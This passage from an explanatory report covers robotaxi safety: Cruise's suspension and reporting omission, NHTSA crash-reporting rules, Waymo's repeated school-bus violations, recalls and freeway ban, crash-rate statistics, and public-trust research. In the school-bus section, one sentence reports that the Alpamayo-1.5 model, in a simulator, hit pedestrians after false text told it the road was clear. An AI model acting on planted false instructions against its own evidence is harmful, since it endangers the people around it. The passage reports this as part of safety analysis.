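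The fines were small compared with the other consequences. Cruise had paused driverless service in every city in October 2023. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It said it would combine Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance and, eventually, self-driving private cars. GM did not give the crash as a reason, but losing more than a year of driverless service had probably slowed Cruise's expansion and made its competitors harder to catch.

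### Did the omission do more damage than the driving?

The DMV's order suspending Cruise's driverless testing permit gives two separate grounds. The first is safety. According to the order, moving with a pedestrian underneath increased the risk of further injury, and Cruise's other cars might do the same. The regulation it cites requires an immediate suspension when public safety demands one, whether or not the company has been candid. The second ground is Cruise's failure to disclose the movement. People often give this as the reason Cruise lost its permits, and Quinn Emanuel came close to doing so when it called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

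The DMV also suspended Cruise's permit to carry the public. According to Times of San Diego, the department said that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Its requirements for reinstatement covered both concerns. Of the eight that Quinn Emanuel lists, five concerned the car's behaviour or Cruise's safety procedures, two concerned disclosure, and the last required Cruise to provide everything it had given NHTSA.

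Regulators also had safety concerns apart from the omission. InsideEVs reports that the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after an earlier crash with a fire truck. NHTSA had the full video the day after the pedestrian crash, and the investigation it opened two weeks later also covered three other incidents involving pedestrians.

The timing partly supports the opposite view. The DMV received the full video on 13 October but did not suspend the permits until 24 October, which seems slow if the driving alone required immediate action. Between those dates, officials told Cruise that it had misled them, and one from the highway patrol said they felt "punked". The department may have needed time to investigate, but the officials' anger probably made leniency less likely. The CPUC's case was entirely about disclosure.

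The orders therefore do not show that the omission did the greater damage. The safety ground was enough to justify a suspension, but nobody can know whether the DMV would have suspended Cruise on that ground if the company had described the dragging on the first morning.

The two causes also call for different remedies. A software update can correct the rule about pulling over, but a regulator that doubts the company's word has less reason to believe that the update works. After the angry meeting with the DMV, a Cruise vice-president wrote that officials "rely on us a lot more than we anticipate". Stanford CIS objects that Cruise, when it talks of rebuilding trust, confuses being trusted with being trustworthy. The DMV addressed trustworthiness by requiring evidence about the cars and a full account of what Cruise had withheld.

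### What companies must report now

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automation since 2021. In December 2024, President-elect Trump's transition team recommended repealing the requirement, according to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. The agency kept it but made it less demanding. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end:

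| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user hit | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage, likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

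Companies must also report some less costly crashes involving automated cars, such as those in which the car hits another vehicle or an object. The deadline runs from when the company learns of a crash, even if from a news story. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Before the change, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update the report. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that it often did not follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies contact it immediately after a notable crash. Companies now have a month to update a report if they learn something materially new about certain items, including the written narrative.

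The Cruise case supports the longer deadline but not the confidence in early contact. Cruise emailed NHTSA the morning after the crash and met the one-day and ten-day deadlines, yet both reports left out the dragging. A five-day deadline would have given its lawyers time to check the facts, but that would have helped only if they had read the report before filing it. The order also lets companies ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential, so the public may not see the part of a report that would describe a second movement.

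In 2026 NHTSA applied for another three years of authority to collect these reports. On 26 June it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated cars, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The agency describes the mandatory reports as a primary source of information about possible defects, so it still depends heavily on companies to describe their own crashes fully.

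## Waymo and the stopped school buses: repeated errors and a recall that did not end them

Cruise lost its driverless permits after one crash. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator and a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has instead had a recurring problem with its cars driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo changed its software in November 2025 and filed a recall the next month, but its cars continued to pass stopped school buses. None of the violations described below caused a collision, and Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

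### Atlanta, Austin and the first fix

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. A local television station broadcast video of this, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had probably happened already, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

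Waymo traced the fault to a software release that reached most of its cars in mid-September. The cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car waiting for a school bus could now calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. This makes sense when a city bus is trying to pull out, but it is dangerous when a school bus is loading children. As at Tempe, the error was in a prediction and in the rule that used it.

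On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a software fix outside its normal schedule. The fix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

On 5 November Waymo also wrote to the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), whose buses its cars had been passing, that it had updated its software. The district's reply of 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter. In one of those five, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

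Those five do not prove the correction failed, because some cars may still have been running the old software. But violations continued after the installation was complete. By 5 December the district had counted 20 violations and Atlanta's public schools had counted six, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. An article filed with the Oregon Legislature describes a four-hour test for which Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. A district official said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards.

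A short test like this can miss an important fault. If the software failed in 1% of encounters, a test with 50 encounters would show no failure about 61% of the time. A parking lot also lacks the traffic and lane layouts of a real bus stop.

### What the recall did

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December 2025. It covered 3,067 cars, all of which had received the new software more than three weeks earlier. With most recalls, the maker has to notify owners and persuade them to bring in their cars. Waymo owns its whole fleet and updates it remotely, so the filing only recorded a repair Waymo had already made.

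The filing links the fault to 12 citations for events between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin district alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Some of the violations missing from the filing may not have led to a citation, but some may have had a different cause, which this correction would not have removed.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo cars passed Austin school buses again on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second time on a special-needs route. Another did so on 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports.

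On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents reported during its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the update. The agency gave no total, but the Austin district knew of 16 violations by 18 November. If NHTSA's count includes those, the total is probably at least 30.

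Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, although schools were closed for much of the summer. Some violations also go uncited. Waymo found the first known case of the September fault through its own monitoring, and that case led to no citation.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The violation of 12 January 2026 shows how a car can pass a bus even after its software has correctly stopped. The NTSB reconstructed it from video in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It happened at about 7:55 in the morning, in clear weather, on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction and a 35 mph limit. Events took this order:

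1. A school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
2. A Waymo car with nobody inside, heading east, stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the second westbound lane.
4. The Waymo's software sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
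5. A fourth vehicle passed the bus in the other eastbound lane.
6. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

The Waymo and five vehicles with human drivers passed the bus. The Waymo had handled the situation better than the others until the remote agent answered its question. Its software had detected what might be a loading school bus, stopped the car, and sent the agent a question about what it could not resolve. Without the agent, the Waymo might have waited until the bus left.

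The recall could not have prevented this, because it dealt with cars that drove on due to a wrong prediction about blocking the bus, and this car drove on after a wrong answer. NHTSA's query therefore has to cover more than whether the November software works as described, and the agency says it will look for the causes of the later incidents.

The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No". The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines two questions: whether the vehicle is a school bus, and whether its signals are on. "No" could mean that the vehicle was another kind of bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the agent could not see any signals. Flashing lights can look dark in a single video frame. The agent may also have seen other drivers passing and inferred that they did not have to stop. Whatever the reason, a yes-or-no answer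 would not convey it to the software.

The answer also carried no indication of how sure the agent was. Suppose the software puts the probability of a loading school bus at 90%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability is still

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.155

or about 16%. The answer is strong evidence, but a one-in-six chance that children are boarding is far too high to justify driving on. Software that treats the same answer as final acts as though the chance were zero.

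Because remote assistance is only advice, the software still has to compare it with what its cameras detect. The Alpamayo-1.5 model failed to do this in a simulator, where false text stating that the road was clear led it to hit pedestrians it otherwise stopped for. Waymo's system is different, but on East Oltorf Street its car also made a dangerous manoeuvre after a false statement, while the evidence against that statement was still in view.

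### What could come between the answer and the manoeuvre

Waymo could add several safeguards, each of which has a cost:

| Safeguard | What it might have changed on 12 January | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask separately about the vehicle, its lights and its stop arms, and allow "can't tell" | The agent could have reported an unclear view | A few seconds more per request |
| Compare the answer with the car's own detections before moving | The car would have stayed if it still detected a stop arm | A false detection could leave the car stuck |
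| Require a second agent to confirm a "No" | Two people would have had to make the same mistake | More staff and longer waits |
| Keep checking while the car moves off slowly | The car might have stopped again before it reached the bus | The car could block a lane partway |

The comparison with the car's own detections seems the most valuable, because it uses evidence the agent may not have. But those detections cannot always override the agent. Companies use remote assistance partly to correct false detections, and a car that ignored every correction would wait indefinitely behind a parked bus with a broken stop arm. A better rule would let a "Yes" hold the car immediately but require a second check when a "No" conflicts with the cameras.

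If the video is dark or badly angled, both agents will probably make the same mistake, so a second agent helps less than it would if their errors were unrelated. With unrelated errors, two agents that were each wrong 2% of the time would both be wrong only once in 2,500 cases. To make shared mistakes less likely, the second agent should have another camera view or a later clip, and should not see the first agent's answer.

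Waiting also does little harm in this situation, since a school bus usually leaves its stop soon and the Waymo had no passenger to delay. Remote assistance is more useful when a car might otherwise be stuck for a long time.

NHTSA had identified the issue before the January event. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, it asked Waymo what part remote assistance plays around stopped school buses, and what criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also asked how Waymo designs changes to the remote staff's interface, and requested video of any assistance given during an incident. Waymo had until 20 January to answer. A Senate investigation has since raised wider concerns about how companies use remote staff, according to School Bus Fleet.

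### Should the cars have stopped running at school hours?

In its November letter, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Four days later Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

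The demand was a large one, covering more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours. There is also a safety argument for refusing it. If Waymo's cars really do pass stopped school buses less often than people do, and if passengers would otherwise travel with human drivers, a suspension could increase the number of illegal passes. Human drivers do not reliably stop for school buses, as the five who passed the bus on East Oltorf Street show.

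But that argument needs evidence that the cars were better around school buses. When the district made its demand, Waymo had just found a fault in how its cars behaved around them, and had not finished analysing the later violations. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to suspend service when it has documented proof that its software is breaking traffic law. He notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead. Since school buses follow fixed routes, Waymo could perhaps also have kept its cars off streets with school bus stops when the buses were running. Either measure would have cost much less than a full suspension, and would have protected children while Waymo found out whether its correction worked.

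### The child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car was empty and had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. The girl got out of a queued vehicle and quickly crossed the road, passing between it and the vehicle ahead. The Waymo had been travelling at 17 mph and was braking when it struck her, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

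A careful human driver might also have hit a child who appeared so suddenly, so it would be unfair to count this crash as simply another failure around schools. It is still unclear whether the car should have been going more slowly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists warning signs that were present, including other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles. Under the braking assumptions that the NTSB used for the Ford crashes, a car needs about 15 feet to stop from 17 mph and about 6 feet from 10 mph. If the girl came into view when the car was between 6 and 15 feet away, the lower speed would have prevented the collision.

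The aftermath compares well with that of the Cruise crash. The Waymo stopped almost immediately and stayed where it was. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day.

### Flooded roads and construction zones

Waymo filed two more recalls in the first half of 2026 or shortly after it. As with the school buses, trouble continued after the company had applied a remedy:

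| Recall | Fault | Cars | Remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 10 December 2025 | Drove on to avoid blocking the bus | 3,067 | New software by 17 November 2025 | Most reported incidents came later |
| Flooded roads, 6 May 2026 | Slowed for deep water on faster roads but did not stop | 3,791 | Interim limits on where and when cars drive | Service suspensions in four cities in May |
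| Freeway construction, 2 July 2026 | Entered closed roads or lanes at speed | 3,871 | New software by 29 June 2026 | Three cars entered a freeway closure in November |

The flood recall followed an event on 20 April 2026 on a road with a 40 mph limit. An empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but its planner slowed the car when it should have stopped it, and the car drove into the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that Waymo applied the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. These limits were evidently not enough. In May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

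The construction-zone recall covered 13 events. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

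In this last explanation, as in the school-bus fault, a rule with a good purpose outranked one that mattered more at that moment. A company can correct the ranking for the case it has found, but the same rules may conflict again in a situation nobody has tested.

Passengers in a driverless car can do little when this happens. In May, a man and his fiancée were riding through a construction zone with police behind them when, he said, the car sped up. He recalled telling her, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo," according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The car eventually left the highway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

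Waymo returned to freeways from 25 June with software that slowed a car when it might be in a construction zone. The remedy also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one, so the quality of their answers matters more.

Three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame in early November, on the 5th according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, Potter reports, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it.

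### California's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from operating its cars without a human driver on any freeway in the state. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. It said the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May. The freeway ban will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

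The state's permit list, California DMV (2026), includes Waymo among the companies authorised to run driverless cars as of 5 November. The list predates the order, so it does not show the restriction. The order changed the conditions of Waymo's authorisation but did not withdraw it. Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

The DMV's order is narrower than the one that suspended Cruise, and the DMV does not accuse Waymo of hiding anything. California had adopted rules in April to strengthen oversight and enforcement (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Restricting driving on one type of road suits a fault that occurs there, and it gives the company a reason to fix the fault quickly.

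Waymo then paused freeway service in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, described in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still developing a remedy for this. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

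### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's main defence is that its cars crash much less often than people do. In late 2025 it reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, than human drivers in the cities where it operates, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Peña's claim of "twelve times fewer" pedestrian injury crashes restates the 92% figure. Potter reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

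These figures are more informative than Tesla's for FSD, because nobody was behind the wheel to prevent a crash. NPR also reports that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

The percentage reduction in serious crashes is imprecise because such crashes are rare. If Waymo's cars had two over a distance in which human drivers would have had 22, the reduction would be 91%, but chance alone would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 99%. The cars would still be clearly safer by this measure, but a change from 91% to 95% could easily be random.

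The evidence on deaths is weaker still. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025. The US average is roughly one road death per 80 million miles, so average drivers would have had only one or two over that distance. A record of none, or of two or three, would be weak evidence of the long-term rate.

The human benchmark may also be wrong, because robotaxi companies have to report many minor crashes that ordinary drivers never report. In 2024 the city of Austin recorded two collisions involving self-driving cars, while federal figures showed up to two dozen, according to a count by The Texas Tribune (2026). A comparison therefore has to use the same kinds of crash for both groups, preferably crashes that cause injuries, and the same kinds of road. Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways only in 2025, so its earlier record comes from streets where crashes are more frequent but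 usually happen at lower speeds.

Even a large error in the benchmark would probably not reverse the result. If the true human rate of injury crashes were only half the rate Waymo used, the 82% reduction would shrink to 64%. Outsiders still depend on Waymo for the mileage figures and most of the crash reports, but there is good evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets.

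Residents can see more crashes even as the crash rate per mile, which Waymo cites, falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. For example, a fleet that drives four times as far and crashes 25% less often per mile will have three times as many crashes.

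### Why a safer fleet can repeat one violation

As with FSD, a low average crash rate can hide a specific fault. Most miles do not involve a school bus, so a fleet can avoid the common causes of injury, such as speeding, drunk driving and inattention at junctions, and still handle stopped buses badly.

Most illegal passes also end without a collision. If one in 1,000 led to a child being hit, fifty violations would have about a 5% chance of producing such a crash, so a dangerous fault could go a long time without causing one. Waymo noted in its recall filing that its sensors could still detect pedestrians while a car was passing a bus. That probably lowers the risk, but in the Santa Monica crash the car detected a child too late to stop.

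When a person illegally passes a school bus, the cause may be distraction or impatience, and the next driver may well stop. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a fault that appears in Atlanta can appear in Austin the same week. School Transportation News reports that Austin ISD now sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes by all drivers, and that fewer of those drivers are repeat offenders. Waymo's 20 violations are a tiny share of that total, but they came from one design, and the cars kept breaking the same law after citations and a software update. The shared software also has an advantage, because Waymo can install a working correction in every car within two weeks.

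The 7,000 and the 20 don't show whether Waymo's cars handle buses better than people do, because both leave out how often drivers met a bus and stopped. Twenty violations in 2,000 encounters would be a failure rate of 1%, while 20 in 200,000 would be 0.01%. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered. The agency could test Peña's claim and whether the recall worked if it had those figures for the months before and after the update, and a rate for human drivers measured by the buses' cameras.

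## What surveys and experiments show about public trust after crashes

Most Americans don't want to ride in a car that drives itself, although Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% of the 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, and only 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable. Surveys are much better at measuring distrust than at identifying its cause. Highly publicised crashes are an obvious possible explanation, and fear rose after the Uber crash in Tempe.

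### AAA's yearly survey

AAA, a federation of US motoring clubs, has asked drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, would trust it, or are unsure. In the first survey, three-quarters were afraid (Automotive Fleet, *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). The share fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% late that year (Korosec, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, 2018). In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, and a Tesla driver died in a crash in California. When AAA surveyed drivers again in April, 73% were afraid (Insurance Journal, *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles*, May 2018). A year later the figure was still 71% (AAA, *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2019).

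The series then breaks. In AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020), the organisation warned that it had changed its method and that the results were not directly comparable with earlier years. These are the results from 2022 onwards:

| Survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| 2023 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

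The percentages of respondents who were afraid in 2022 to 2024 come from Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, and the 2025 row comes from F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). The "unsure" figures for 2022 and 2023 are 100% minus the percentages for the other two answers.

The share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars fell from 71% in 2019 to 55% in 2022, but this doesn't show growing acceptance. In the survey AAA (2017) published, 19% of drivers said they would trust the car and only 4% were unsure. By 2022, fewer trusted it and about 30% were unsure. The new survey method probably made "unsure" easier to choose, and some people who would once have answered "afraid" chose it.

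Small changes from year to year also mean little. Kelley Blue Book's 2025 survey sampled 888 adults and had a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. If the 2024 survey was about as precise, the margin for the difference between the two years is about 6 points, so the fall from 66% to 61% could be due to chance. The 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023 is too large for chance to explain.

AAA does not appear to have published a 2026 result. Land Line's 2026 article on the federal investigation of Tesla's FSD, *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, still cited the 2025 survey.

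### Did the crashes cause the fear?

The strongest evidence that crashes affect public trust comes from 2018. The two surveys were only about four months apart, which left little time for other causes to change opinion, and a 10-point rise is larger than chance would normally produce in samples the size of AAA's 2019 survey of 1,008 people.

Even so, the share of people who were afraid had fallen by 15 points during 2017, so it could change a lot without a fatal crash. If the 63% in late 2017 was unusually low, because of chance or a run of good news, the next figure would probably have been higher anyway. The surveys also had no comparison group, because the whole country heard about the crashes at about the same time. A stronger study would interview the same people before and after a crash, and compare those who had heard about it with those who had not.

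The later surveys fit the crash explanation less well. AAA usually carries out the survey in January, so the big rise in fear in 2023 came months before the Cruise crash that October. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, said the organisation was "not expecting such a dramatic decline in trust", according to Automotive Fleet. In the first survey after the Cruise crash, fear was 2 points lower than the year before. AAA blamed an accumulation of well-publicised incidents, and many smaller stories could have raised fear even though one dramatic crash did not. But this explanation is hard to test because any bad news from the previous year could count as support for it.

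People also have economic objections to driverless cars. Researchers at UC San Diego analysed answers from 4,631 members of Pew's survey panel and found that about 85% expected the cars to cost jobs. About 46% thought they would widen the income gap, while 6% thought they would narrow it, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026). The lead author, Behram Wali, directly links willingness to ride to these fears. But the link can't be simple, because people with more education and income were both more willing to ride and more likely to expect economic harm.

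### People who have ridden in one

In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. The gap may partly reflect who chooses to ride, since people who already like the idea are more likely to book a robotaxi.

Self-selection could account for the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. Only 5% of adults had ridden, so comfortable riders make up about 2% of the population and comfortable non-riders just under 5%. If riding changed nobody's mind, about 30% of the people who were already comfortable took a ride, compared with 3% of everyone else. That ninefold difference is large but not absurd, especially as some enthusiasts live in cities with robotaxis or travel to them.

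Asking riders whether they changed their minds partly avoids this problem. In a survey by Cox Automotive, a car-industry services company, 83% of riders said their view of self-driving cars had improved, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). This is better evidence that rides improve opinions, although it relies on people remembering what they used to think. It still cannot show how frightened people would react to a ride, because most of them stayed away. Researchers could find out by offering free rides to people chosen at random and surveying everyone who received an offer, including those who refused.

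The surveys also disagree about how many people have ridden in a robotaxi. Cox found 18%, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Pew found 5%, and Batur and Pendyala found about 7% in a national survey of 8,567 adults from February and March 2026. Chance cannot explain differences this large in samples of this size. Cox may have reached an unusual group of people, or some of them may have counted a ride in a Tesla with its driver assistance on. Either would make the 83% less informative about robotaxis.

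Polls in cities where robotaxis operate would also include people who encounter the cars as pedestrians or drivers but have never booked one. But companies choose those cities partly for their politics, weather and number of willing customers, so a simple comparison with other cities would have the same weakness as comparing riders with non-riders. Surveying the same city before and after the service arrives would be better.

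Learning about self-driving technology seems to raise trust less than riding in it does. Pavlov (2026) reports in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* that the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, but a trust index from the research company J.D. Power hardly moved.

### How much safer than a person?

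In the Cox survey, 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted robotaxis to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 Americans to measure how much safer people want self-driving cars to be, and why. They registered their predictions in advance.

In the first study, 1,745 people moved a slider to show the minimum safety they would require before accepting a ride. The scale ran from 0%, meaning as many accidents as the average driver, to 100%, meaning none. Half of the participants answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver working for Uber or Lyft. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

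Participants also estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. People who thought they drove more safely than a car with 75% fewer accidents had less than a quarter of the odds of accepting that car, compared with people who thought they drove less safely than it.

Participants could not rate themselves worse than average on that slider, so the second study asked 896 people to rank themselves and the car among US drivers. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. Those who ranked themselves above a given level were again less willing to accept a car at that level, but the link was weaker than in the first study. For a car at the 75th percentile, their odds of accepting it were about half those of other participants.

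The third study tested whether people demand so much safety because they overrate themselves. Researchers told half of 1,925 online workers that most people wrongly believe they are better than average. This lowered their self-image from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and it lowered the safety they required of a human driver. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, it had no significant effect on the safety they required of a self-driving car. Overall, participants wanted the car to be safer than 79% of drivers and the human to be safer than 68%.

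People who are overconfident in their driving tend to demand safer self-driving cars, but contrary to prediction, reducing their overconfidence did not reduce their demands. This undermines the idea that overconfidence causes these demands. People seem to set a higher standard because the driver is a machine. Shariff and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person.

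The researchers recruited the third study's participants on 22 May 2018, two months after the Tempe crash and on the day AAA announced that fear had risen. This timing may have contributed to the results by making people stricter about self-driving cars in general, but it would not explain the similar gaps in the other studies.

Some of the demand is also reasonable. The average accident rate includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, so a sober and careful person who switched to a car that was 10% safer than average might be worse off. The researchers contrast this with an estimate by the research organisation RAND that, over 30 years, allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer would save hundreds of thousands more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. These cars could therefore save lives overall while putting the safest drivers at greater risk.

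Shariff and colleagues suspect that advertising safety makes people react worse to crashes. They cite experiments by Koehler and Gershoff on betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of harm from something meant to protect. Participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, although the second was safer overall. By analogy, a company that promises to end human error may lose more trust after one death than a company that promises only convenience, though none of these studies tested this on cars.

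People often tell pollsters that outside checks or a human backup driver would reassure them. In AAA's 2020 survey, 69% said they would feel safer with a backup driver and 47% if the car had passed rigorous testing. In a poll released in April 2026, 61% said that binding minimum safety standards set by the government would deal with their worries, and 78% supported compulsory crash reporting. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for such rules, so the wording may have favoured them (*New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles*). The answers are also predictions, and people may be no better at predicting how they would react to a safety certificate than how they would react to a ride.

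### Who gets the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A person and a machine shared control, one driving and the other supervising. In some versions the supervisor wrongly took over and steered into the pedestrian. In others the driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the supervisor failed to step in, which is roughly what happened at Tempe.

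When only one of them made a mistake, that one received far more blame, whether it was the human or the machine. When both did, participants blamed the human more in all five studies, but by very different amounts:

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3, choice between killing one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
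| 4, written as a newspaper report | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5, repeat of study 4 in a national sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

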